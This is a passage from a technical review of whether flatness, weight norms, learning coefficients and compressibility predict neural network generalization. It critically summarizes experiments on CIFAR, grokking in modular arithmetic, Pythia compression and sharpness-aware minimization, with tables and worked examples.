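| A | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 7 |
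| D | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The pair B and C doesn't count, because B is less sharp but has the larger norm. The other five pairs count. A has a smaller gap than B, C and D, as expected, but B and C both have larger gaps than D, so the contradiction rate is 2/5, or 40%. Measures unrelated to the gap would give a rate of about 50%.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each architecture and optimizer, the researchers trained about 50 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, and kept the 24 to 58 whose training loss was at most 0.01. Some versions lacked batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard spread. The table gives contradiction rates for networks trained with SGD.

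| Networks | Trace, parameter norm | Finite-scale trace, parameter norm | Trace, function norm | Finite-scale trace, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18, no normalization | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no normalization | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| These four groups pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
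| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet, no normalization | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |

The distance over which sharpness was measured mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. For ResNet18 without normalization, switching to the finite-scale trace cut the rate of contradictions with the parameter norm from 49.5% to 3.4%. For VGG13 without normalization, the largest eigenvalue gave rates of 59.0% and 5.6%, almost the same as the trace.

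When paired with the finite-scale trace, the function norm was more robust than the parameter norm to pooling networks of different architectures. The parameter norm's contradiction rate was at most 6% within each of the four CIFAR-10 groups but 29.9% in the pool, because the size of a network's weights isn't comparable across architectures. The function norm's pooled rate was 2.1%.

Pairing the ordinary trace with the function norm did not always make the ordinary trace reliable. For ResNet18 trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the two together had a contradiction rate of 44.1%. The finite-scale trace reduced that rate to 3.6%.

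No pair of measures worked well for WideResNet without normalization. The best of the sixteen pairs had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, hardly lower than the 29.1% error rate of the function norm alone. This failure is not visible in a larger pool of 223 networks that includes this group, where the finite-scale trace and function norm had a contradiction rate of 2.7%. Only about 4% of the network pairs in that pool are within this group, so the pooled rate can be low even when the measures work poorly for one architecture.

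The contradiction rate also ignores every pair of networks on which the two measures disagree. The 30 ResNet18 networks form 435 pairs. The ordinary trace alone orders 55.4% of them wrongly, and the function norm alone 25.7%. Together with the joint rate of 1.2%, these figures imply that the two measures agree on only 84 pairs and order one of those wrongly. The joint rate therefore excludes the other 351 pairs, about four fifths of the total. The finite-scale trace alone orders only 13.3% of pairs wrongly and agrees with the function norm on about 63% of all pairs, so its joint rate of 1.5% is much better evidence.

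### What the second measure adds

Cheng and colleagues also fit the gap with a weighted sum of one sharpness measure and one norm, and report R², the share of the variation in the gap that the sum accounts for. With 34 networks, random numbers used as the second measure would on average account for about 3% of the variation that the first left unexplained.

Noise in the measures allows a larger gain. If two measures are independent noisy estimates of the gap itself, their ratios R²/(1 − R²) add to give the ratio for the fit with both. For VGG13, the finite-scale trace alone has an R² of 0.82 and the function norm alone has an R² of 0.30, so their ratios are 4.56 and 0.43. The sum is 4.98, which gives an R² of 0.83. The actual fit with both measures has an R² of 0.97. The last column below applies this calculation to each group.

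| Networks | Finite-scale trace alone | Function norm alone | Both | Expected if both estimate one quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG13 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18, no normalization | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| VGG13, no normalization | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| WideResNet | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer (AdamW) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
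| WideResNet, no normalization | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

For ResNet18 and VGG13 with normalization, the gain is clearly larger than noise in a single property would produce. In most other rows, the difference is too small to interpret with so few networks, and in the vision transformer, nothing is left for a second property to explain.

The parameter norm sometimes adds even less. In VGG13 without normalization, adding it to the finite-scale trace raises R² only from 0.70 to 0.72. Its coefficient is negative, so a larger norm goes with a smaller gap when sharpness is held fixed. This pair's contradiction rate is only 3.0%, so a low contradiction rate doesn't establish that both measures contribute.

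It is also unclear whether the function norm measures complexity. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss, and cross-entropy loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If a network scores the wrong one of two classes 2 points above the right one, the loss is 2.1, and doubling the scores raises it to 4.0. Doubling the scores also doubles the function norm but leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. The function norm may therefore succeed partly because it detects networks that are overconfident when they are wrong. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error rates would help separate the two explanations.

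### Four summaries of one set of eigenvalues

*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) compares measures computed from the Hessian: the trace, the largest eigenvalue, half the log-determinant, and the soft rank. Half the log-determinant also appears in the code length of a linear model. The soft rank is the ridge count of the Hessian, with the weight decay coefficient as the ridge.

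These summaries can rank two minima in opposite orders. Suppose the ridge is 0.01, one minimum has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 100, and another has 100 eigenvalues of 0.1. The first minimum is ten times sharper by trace (100 versus 10), but the second has the higher soft rank (about 91 versus 1).

Shoham and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer the soft rank. They assume the model is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and that neither its errors nor its confidence is correlated with the derivatives of its outputs. For large samples and weak weight decay, the expected gap in loss is then close to the soft rank divided by the number of examples. A soft rank of 500 and 20,000 examples would give a gap of about 0.025.

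Uncalibrated models need a correction factor equal to the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by the error the model's confidence implies. Suppose a model always gives its preferred one of two classes a probability of 90%. The implied error is 0.18. If the model is right 90% of the time, the actual error is also 0.18 and the factor is 1. If it is right 80% of the time, the actual error is 0.34, and the expected gap nearly doubles with the same curvature.

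One cannot estimate this factor from the training set of an overfitted network. If the model in the example gets every training answer right, the factor is 0.11 on the training data but may be well above 1 on new data. Shoham and colleagues conclude that only the part of the gap that comes from curvature can be estimated from training data.

They trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 5,000 to 20,000 examples, varying the weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They used the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. It is easier to compute and closely approximates the Hessian at a minimum.

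| Measure, from training data | Kendall's τ with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Half log-determinant | 0.82 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The soft rank and the log-determinant agree closely, as expected from the derivative formula that links them. The other two measures score poorly, which shows how much the results depend on how one summarizes the eigenvalues. An effective dimension can predict the generalization gap well on networks where ordinary sharpness hardly predicts it.

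Some of the advantage of soft rank and log-determinant may come from the weight decay coefficient, which varied between runs and appears in their formulas but not in those for the trace and largest eigenvalue. The networks also differed in architecture, dataset and number of examples, so a high τ overall doesn't guarantee a good ranking when only one of these changes. In tests on subsets of the networks, the correlation was higher for better-calibrated models and lower for more overfitted ones, with the largest drop for soft rank.

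The theory also predicts that sharper minima are better when the aim is to recover the true weights of a calibrated model rather than to predict well, because the data determine the weights more precisely at such minima. The expected squared error of the recovered weights is proportional to the sum of the inverse eigenvalues.

### Compressing the Pythia language models

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of the learning coefficient λ with how compressible language models are. Their code-length theorem suggests that models with a larger λ should need more bits. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order, and took checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000.

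Urdshals and colleagues compressed the networks by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They first capped extreme weights at a threshold chosen to minimize the rounded model's loss. They then looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 lowers the geometric average of the probability given to the correct next word by about 39%. The learning coefficient, in contrast, describes the limit of very small rises.

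For each model, the required number of levels increased with the estimated λ, and a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 over a large part of training. The fits exclude some checkpoints. Other tolerances gave similar curves. A cruder form of quantization, which set the limit at the largest weight, gave worse linear fits.

This is weaker evidence for the theory than the R² suggests, mainly because both quantities tend to rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives curves much like those against λ. Two steadily rising quantities can fit a line well without any direct connection. For example, at steps that double from 2,000 to 64,000, a linear fit between the logarithm of the step and the square root of the step has an R² of 0.94. Comparing the changes between successive checkpoints would remove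 much of this shared trend.

The formula also predicts that the number of bits per weight, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels, is proportional to λ, whereas the plots and fits use the number of levels itself. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. Between 10 and 20 levels, for instance, a straight line relates a number to its logarithm with an R² of 0.99. The predicted number of bits is also far too small. With λ = 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the leading term is half a millionth of a bit per weight, which would leave almost every weight with only one possible value.

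Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the estimates of λ. Urdshals and colleagues used a pull of γ = 300 and an nβ of 30. For a quadratic loss, these settings add a ridge of 300/30 = 10 to the Hessian's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.1 would then add only 0.005 to the estimate, although it adds 1/2 to the true λ. The plotted quantity may therefore be closer to the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues, with a very large ridge, than to the exponent in the volume law.

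Urdshals and colleagues also damaged the models in other ways, which gave a rough comparison with sharpness. When they added random noise in proportion to each weight's size, checkpoints with a larger λ mostly tolerated less of it. When they added the same amount of noise to every weight, the pattern was irregular, probably because the sizes of the weights changed during training. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly confirmed the link between λ and compressibility, but for the largest model the curve flattened late in training.

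None of these comparisons involves a generalization gap. As training continues, a language model usually predicts text better while its estimated λ goes up, so a larger λ here does not mean a worse model. The experiment connects λ to compressibility, but linking compressibility to performance on new data requires separate arguments.

### Measures that move during grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then improves suddenly. The usual test case is modular addition, in which the network learns to compute the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. Because training accuracy is already close to 100% before the improvement, researchers can follow a measure as the network goes from memorizing to generalizing, without changing the architecture or the data.

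Cullen and colleagues tracked the learning coefficient λ and the Hessian trace in a two-layer network with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units that square their input. Averaged over 100 random seeds, both measures peaked before the network generalized, then fell as accuracy on new data rose. After accuracy levelled off, the learning coefficient kept falling towards a plateau, while the trace started to rise.

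Sharpness and λ gave nearly the same information during the transition but later diverged, so they are not the same quantity even along one training run. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps simplifying the network while the remaining directions become steeper. The network's predictions on new data hardly change during this later period, so the divergence does not indicate which measure is the better guide to generalization.

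The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive for λ do not explain the fall. For a solution that generalizes, their general formula is K(3p − 1)/2 for K hidden units, which gives 80,896 in this network, only 512 less than half the number of weights. For a memorizing solution, the formula gives at most pK/2, or 27,136. The memorizing value is lower because its derivation treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights, so comparing the two values directly would lead one to expect λ to rise. Cullen and colleagues note that λ would be smaller than the general formula gives if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units. For λ to fall below 27,136, the network would have to use about a third of its units or fewer.

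Measured values of λ at the end of training grew in proportion to the width, as the formula predicts, but networks of every width generalized. A lower λ went with better generalization during the training of a single network. Applying the same rule across widths would wrongly predict that narrow networks generalize better than wide ones.

In other experiments the parameter norm followed a similar path. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that the norm rises during memorization and then falls, and that the network generalizes when the norm reaches a particular value. At one strength of weight decay, this value stayed near 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates, even though the time to generalize varied sevenfold. The value changed with the strength of weight decay and grew with p, so there is no universal threshold. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026)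 also reports that five models of the same width generalized at similar norms, with a spread of about 15%.

Networks can grok without a fall in their norm. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay grokked on modular addition and subtraction while their norm increased throughout. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites work on deeper networks trained on MNIST in which the rank of the internal features was a better indicator of generalization than the norm. The fall in the norm seen in many cases of grokking may therefore be due more to weight decay than to the change from memorizing to generalizing.

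Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the hypothesis that the logarithm of the time grokking takes depends linearly on the change in n·L + λ ln n, the leading part of the code length. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected direction but a low R², and the same test on a small model of how networks store features was inconclusive.

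### Task difficulty and the learning coefficient

Lakkapragada also asked whether λ rises with the difficulty of a task. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The inputs had 100 numbers each but varied in only r independent directions. The estimated λ rose with r in an almost straight line (R² = 0.998).

The narrow layer of each autoencoder also had r units, so the networks were larger for harder tasks. Each additional unit adds the same number of weights, so the weight count is also linear in r. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether λ depends on the data or on the size of the network.

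Linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs have the same confound, but their results can be compared with theory. If the target needs all r units, the learning coefficient should be 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada's fitted curve has the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so its shape is right but its values are too low.

Estimates for polynomials of increasing degree were also lower than half the degree, the value Lakkapragada expected. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials can't agree everywhere on an interval. For degrees below the number of training examples, 500, a more likely reason is that high powers of small inputs are tiny. For example, 0.5 to the twentieth power is about one millionth, so at that input the loss hardly depends on that term's coefficient, and the estimator's pull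 towards the starting point hides what little curvature there is.

In a brief test across architectures, Lakkapragada compared two models on a sine-wave regression task. One was a wide ReLU network that memorized the data, and the other was a linear model built from sine and cosine waves that generalized. The memorizing network had the smaller estimated λ, the opposite of what one would want from a complexity measure. Lakkapragada attributes this to the network's many redundant weights.

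## Experiments that alter training and track the measures

Sharpness and the generalization gap can rise and fall together because both depend on something else, such as the learning rate. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that SGD found flatter solutions than full-batch training and generalized better, but cautions that the flatness and the better generalization could both result from a good match between the architecture and the data.

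Deliberately changing the training gives stronger evidence. If a measure changes a lot while generalization stays the same, the measure doesn't control generalization. If both change, the result is harder to interpret, because any penalty or new training setting that alters a network's sharpness or norm also alters other properties.

### Good penalties and good measures

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two questions about weight decay: whether penalizing the squared norm improves a network in a given setting, and whether, among many trained networks, those with smaller norms generalize better. They expect a measure that ranks many networks well by generalization to be a promising penalty, but a penalty may be useful even if it ranks networks badly.

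For example, suppose weight decay lowers the norm of one architecture from 100 to 80 and its gap from 10 points to 8. In a second architecture, it lowers the norm from 300 to 250 and the gap from 5 points to 4. The norm and the gap fall together in both architectures. But both networks of the second architecture have larger norms and smaller gaps than either network of the first, so Kendall's coefficient over the four networks is −0.33.

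### The fragility audit

Zhang and Louis tested how much a measure changes when a change in training hardly affects test error. They kept the data and architecture fixed and varied only the optimizer or the learning rate. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Approximate path norm | Trend as the training set grows |
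|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | 100,000 at the smallest size | Falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam, 0.01 | 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 at the smallest sizes | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training images. With SGD, it was near 500 and slowly fell. With Adam at the same learning rate, it climbed from about 0.01 to 1 over the run. In a third test, on a two-class version of the dataset, the researchers corrupted a growing share of the labels, and a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the path norm's trend.

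Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimizer changes which interpolating solution training finds, as it does in linear regression. Distances from the starting weights and several PAC-Bayes measures also changed shape when the optimizer changed. Margin-based measures behaved more consistently over time.

Each measure was scored by how much it varies among runs with nearly equal test error, after removing the variation due to random seeds. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures were unstable, while the number of weights scored close to zero. A low score is clearly not enough, since the number of weights is stable only because it doesn't depend on training.

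One objection is that optimizers affect which function a network learns, so a good measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree, and claim only that a measure should stay the same when the predictions do. Equal test error doesn't fully establish that two networks make the same predictions, because they can misclassify different images. Still, a measure that changes a millionfold while the error barely changes can't serve as an estimate of the error.

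One leading PAC-Bayes measure was steadier across optimizers but barely distinguished MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its main term is the squared norm of the weights divided by 4σ², where σ is the amount of noise the weights tolerate. As the training set grew, ResNet-50's true error fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10, but the measure showed none of this difference. It could be useful for comparing training runs on one dataset, but not for explaining why one dataset is harder than another.

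### Two training schedules, one function

In the audit's clearest case, the function stays exactly the same, so there are no test errors to compare. Normalization layers make many networks roughly scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. For exactly scale-invariant networks, Zhang and Louis proved that training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and an adjusted weight decay.

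To see why, suppose someone doubles all the weights of such a network. The loss stays the same, but the gradient halves, because the weights must now move twice as far to produce the same change in the function. Reproducing the original run with doubled weights therefore requires steps twice as long from gradients half as large, so the learning rate must be four times as large.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Without it, the weights end up larger, and a growing learning rate can compensate. If the run with weight decay uses a learning rate of 0.1, a decay coefficient of 0.0005 and no momentum, the weights in the run without decay grow relative to it by a factor of 1.00005 per step. After 100,000 steps they are about 148 times larger, and the learning rate in the run without decay has grown about 22,000-fold.

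The two networks make identical predictions, but the second has a squared norm 22,000 times larger and Hessian eigenvalues 22,000 times smaller. The second network is therefore far more complex than the first if complexity is measured by norm, but far simpler if it is measured by ordinary sharpness.

This also casts doubt on the common explanation that weight decay helps by keeping the norm small. That explanation can't be right for an exactly scale-invariant network, because a run without weight decay passes through the same functions while its norm keeps growing. Weight decay instead controls the size of each step relative to the weights. Most real networks have some layers that are not scale-invariant, such as the final classifier, and the norm may matter directly in those layers.

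### Compressed networks and random ones

Zhang and Louis criticize the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues for a different reason. As the training set grew, the complexity term stayed nearly flat, while the compressed network's training error rose to track its test error. They conclude that the bound reflects the quality of the compression more than the reasons the original network generalizes.

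The complexity term is flat partly because of the method, since fixing the size of the random subspace in which the network trains roughly fixes the number of bits. The bound is still valid, and with a constant number of bits its limit on the gap still shrinks as examples are added. The rising training error is a more serious problem, because the bound then describes a small model that no longer fits its training data. The puzzle is why large models generalize when they fit their training data perfectly.

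The measure that tracked the difficulty of the data is the probability that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is a code length for the labels, L, in bits. Ignoring small terms, a bound based on this length limits the average error to 1 − 2^(−L/n), where n is the number of training examples. If 10,000 two-class labels take 1,000 bits, the limit is about 7%. If they take 10,000 bits, as random labels typically would, the limit is 50%, the error rate of guessing.

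On two-class versions of the three datasets, this bound was close to the measured errors and matched their slopes and order. It also rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels.

Zhang and Louis recommend the bound as a reference point for testing other measures, but they list several limits. They computed the probability with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network whose features stay fixed, so their calculation misses any benefit from feature learning. The bound covers the average error of random networks that fit the data, not the error of a particular trained network. It depends only on the architecture and the data, so it doesn't show what, if anything, is simple about a particular trained solution.

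### Training a network away from flatness

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) used grokking to compare relative flatness and neural collapse as possible causes of generalization. In neural collapse, a network's internal features for each class bunch tightly together. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, this bunching began while the network was still memorizing. The relative flatness measure, which is high for sharp solutions, stayed high until about when the network started to generalize, then dropped steeply.

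To go beyond timing, they trained networks to avoid each property. Penalizing the bunching in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 prevented neural collapse without changing accuracy. Rewarding sharpness had a large effect. The table shows results for a 10-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class dataset. For the last two rows, they removed the reward partway through training.

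| Quantity | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new images, reward kept throughout | about 60% | about 38% |
| Best accuracy | about 78% | about 43% |
| Sharpness just before removing the reward | 2,210 | 22,213 |
| Sharpness at the end of training | 1.91 | 313 |

Accuracy on new images rose after the researchers removed the reward. This resembles grokking, which doesn't normally occur in these settings. They found the same with two small pretrained language models. They argue from these results that relative flatness is necessary for generalization, provided that the features represent the data well and similar inputs have the same label.

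The experiment supports a weaker claim better than this one. On ImageNet-100, the solutions found under the reward were about 70 times sharper. Those networks still generalized, but their accuracy was about five percentage points lower. Han and colleagues also applied standard regularization after removing the reward, which may account for some of the recovery. They note that encouraging flatter solutions does not substantially improve generalization.

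It is also unclear what the reward changed. Han and colleagues replaced relative flatness with a simpler upper bound on it. For a single example, the bound is the squared norm of the final layer's weights, times the squared length of the features entering that layer, times one minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. A network can increase this product with larger weights, larger features or less confident predictions. Any of these might harm generalization for reasons unrelated to sharpness, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharpness from the effects of norm or confidence.

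Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found another problem with this bound. Adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class shifts all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Exact relative flatness also stays the same, but the bound changes. For example, if two classes have one weight each, 1 and −1, the squared norm is 2. Adding 10 to each gives 11 and 9, with a squared norm of 202, so the bound is 101 times larger for the same predictions.

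Opazo repairs the penalty by subtracting the average of the class weights before computing the norm. In 45 paired tests of a single training step, the original penalty pushed networks with identical predictions towards different predictions, while the repaired penalty kept their predictions aligned. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, generalization fell substantially under such interventions and recovered afterwards. Evidence that the interventions specifically delay generalization after memorization, as in grokking, was less consistent.

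### Training a network towards flatness

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested whether training for flatness makes a model go from memorizing to generalizing, as it should if flatness drives that change. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers to add modulo 97 or 113, showing them 30% of the number pairs. The models were trained with no regularization, with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), with weight decay, or with both SAM and weight decay. A run counted as generalizing if it exceeded 99% accuracy on both training and held-out pairs.

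None of the 180 runs with SAM alone or the 20 runs without regularization generalized. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized. The table gives averages for one-layer transformers adding modulo 113, for selected values of the SAM radius ρ, the distance within which SAM searches for the highest loss.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Final held-out accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Han and colleagues' bound |
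|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.000013 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 1, with weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.27 | 2,072 |

The second row is strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient. The last row is evidence that it isn't necessary either, at least across different networks. The networks in that row were far sharper than the unregularized ones by both measures and still got nearly every answer right.

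The flattest solutions may be flat partly because the networks are confident in their training answers. Cross-entropy curvature shrinks as this confidence rises, and without weight decay nothing stops the outputs from growing. Harwani criticizes Han and colleagues' bound for depending on confidence, but Hessian eigenvalues have the same weakness. The networks trained with SAM alone also did more than memorize, since their average held-out accuracy ranged from 28% to 45%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

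Combining SAM with weight decay made networks generalize sooner. For a one-layer transformer adding modulo 97, the average time to generalize fell from 11,169 passes through the data to 2,798 at a SAM radius of 1, then rose to 4,411 at 1.25. Since each SAM step needs two gradient computations, a fourfold reduction in passes is about a twofold reduction in computation. In two-layer networks, the best speed-up was only about twofold in passes.

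Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness, but the final curvatures don't fit this explanation well. In one-layer networks, the fastest combination of SAM and weight decay ended at sharper solutions than weight decay alone. In two-layer networks, the fastest combination ended at much flatter solutions. However, some of the two-layer networks trained with weight decay alone had lost accuracy by the final measurement, so their sharpness may reflect late instability.

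SAM with weight decay also sped up generalization on image and text tasks, including CIFAR-10. Harwani acknowledges that those experiments could not isolate what causes generalization, so the evidence that flatness is not sufficient to cause it comes from modular addition.

### Equal traces and unequal norms

Harwani also built a small example in which flatness can't distinguish memorizing from generalizing. It uses the task from Wen and colleagues' counterexample, where an input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two. In this example, d is 10 and there are 100 training examples.

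The memorizing network has one ReLU unit per training example. Each unit's input weights equal its example, its bias is −9 and its output weight is the example's label. For that example, the weighted sum is 10 and the unit outputs 10 − 9 = 1. Any other input differs in at least one place, which lowers the sum to 8 or less, so the unit outputs 0. The network therefore outputs the correct label for every training example and 0 for every other input.

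The generalizing network has four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Each unit has two nonzero input weights of 1 or −1, a bias of −1, and an output weight equal to the product of its two input weights. Exactly one unit switches on for any input, and that unit gives the correct label.

When the loss is half the mean squared error, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is the average squared length of the output's gradient. In both networks, one unit is on, with value 1. The output's derivative with respect to that unit's output weight is 1, and its derivatives with respect to the unit's ten input weights and bias are each 1 or −1. The squared length is therefore 1 + 10 + 1 = 12, so both traces are 12.

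Each memorizing unit has squared weights that sum to 10 + 81 + 1 = 92, which gives a squared norm of 9,200 for 100 units. Each generalizing unit has a sum of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which gives 16 for four units. Weight decay therefore favours the generalizing network.

Some correct networks, however, have a larger norm than the memorizing one. Harwani's family of solutions includes networks with a unit for each combination of the first C inputs, and the example above has C = 2. With C = 8, the network is still right on every input, but it has 256 units, each with a squared norm of 8 + 49 + 1 = 58, for a total of 14,848. Preferring a small norm favours rules that use few inputs, which helps here because the true rule uses two.

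To explain the speed-up, Harwani analyzed when training can remain at a solution. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable at a minimum only if the largest Hessian eigenvalue is below 2/η, and SAM has a lower threshold. If the largest eigenvalue at the memorizing solution lies between the two thresholds, gradient descent would stay there and SAM would leave.

This doesn't explain why SAM would then settle at the generalizing solution. All 100 nonzero eigenvalues of the memorizing network equal 0.12. In the generalizing network, many examples share a unit, so their gradients partly align, and the largest eigenvalue is about 1 when the examples are spread evenly over the four units. At the same scale, any instability that drives SAM from the memorizing solution would also drive it from the generalizing one. Harwani argues that weight decay selects the solution and SAM speeds the escape,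 but the example clearly supports only the claim about weight decay.

The analysis also assumes squared loss and a simplified form of SAM, while the transformers were trained with cross-entropy. Harwani limits the claim about norms to training with AdamW and SAM, because another optimizer has produced solutions to modular arithmetic that generalize but have much higher norms.

### Sharpness in larger networks

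In 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two hypotheses about adaptive sharpness. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates closely with generalization, and the weak one is that the flattest networks generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. The researchers mostly compared sharpness with test error instead of the generalization gap, and found support for neither.

They began with 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. With normalization, sharpness mainly separated networks trained with dropout or a similar method from those trained without, but this division did not match the test errors.

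The next experiment used 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary images. On sketches and other unusual images, flatter networks did worse. The learning rate is a likely reason. Higher rates went with flatter solutions but also changed the pretrained features more, and those features had helped with unusual images.

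They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence-comparison task with different random seeds. These came from a larger collection in which accuracy on one set of harder sentences ranged from 5% to 55%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on the test sets they highlight.

To check whether size or incomplete training explained these failures, they trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the SAM radius and the data augmentation, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks with the same augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. For vision transformers, the correlation was weak among those with the same augmentation,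 and across all of them it was −0.68 for one version. Sharpness fell as the learning rate rose in both architectures, whether or not the higher rate improved test error.

Diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, show why no single definition of sharpness could work everywhere. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Coefficients of (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1 for both measures, while coefficients of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) give an average-case sharpness of 1.6 and a worst-case sharpness of 0.4. The average-case measure favours rules that use few inputs and the worst-case measure favours rules that spread weight evenly, so the better measure depends on the true rule.

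Later work with more controlled comparisons supports the same conclusion. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers from the same random seeds with and without weight decay, data augmentation or SAM. They used three sharpness measures, including relative flatness. The regularized networks often ended at sharper solutions, yet generalized better and gave more reliable probabilities. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat solutions, frequently increased sharpness on these measures.

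Among unregularized networks, flatter solutions had smaller generalization gaps, but this did not hold among networks trained with augmentation and SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how intricate the learned function is. In small classification tasks, they made the boundary between the classes tighter and found that sharpness could rise even when the network classified new points perfectly. Differences in confidence could instead explain some of the image results, because regularization often lowers the probability a network assigns to its training labels, which raises the curvature of the cross-entropy loss.

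### Whether gradient descent seeks flatness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates two claims in the usual account of why flatness matters. The first is that flat minima generalize better, and the second is that gradient descent tends to find minima surrounded by a large volume of good weights, which are flat. Recent work on training dynamics has complicated the second claim.

With full-batch gradient descent, sharpness usually rises during training. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes how the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This state is called the edge of stability. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5 and the weights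 get closer to the minimum, but at 250 it is −1.5 and they overshoot the minimum by more each step.

Real networks don't diverge at this point, because the swings push them back towards lower curvature. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a description of the average path, which follows the slope of the loss while keeping the sharpness below 2/η. On this account, the learning rate limits sharpness in full-batch gradient descent, but there is no general bias towards flatness below that limit. The limit helps explain why sharpness followed the learning rate in the 2023 experiments, although those measured adaptive sharpness and the theory concerns ordinary sharpness.

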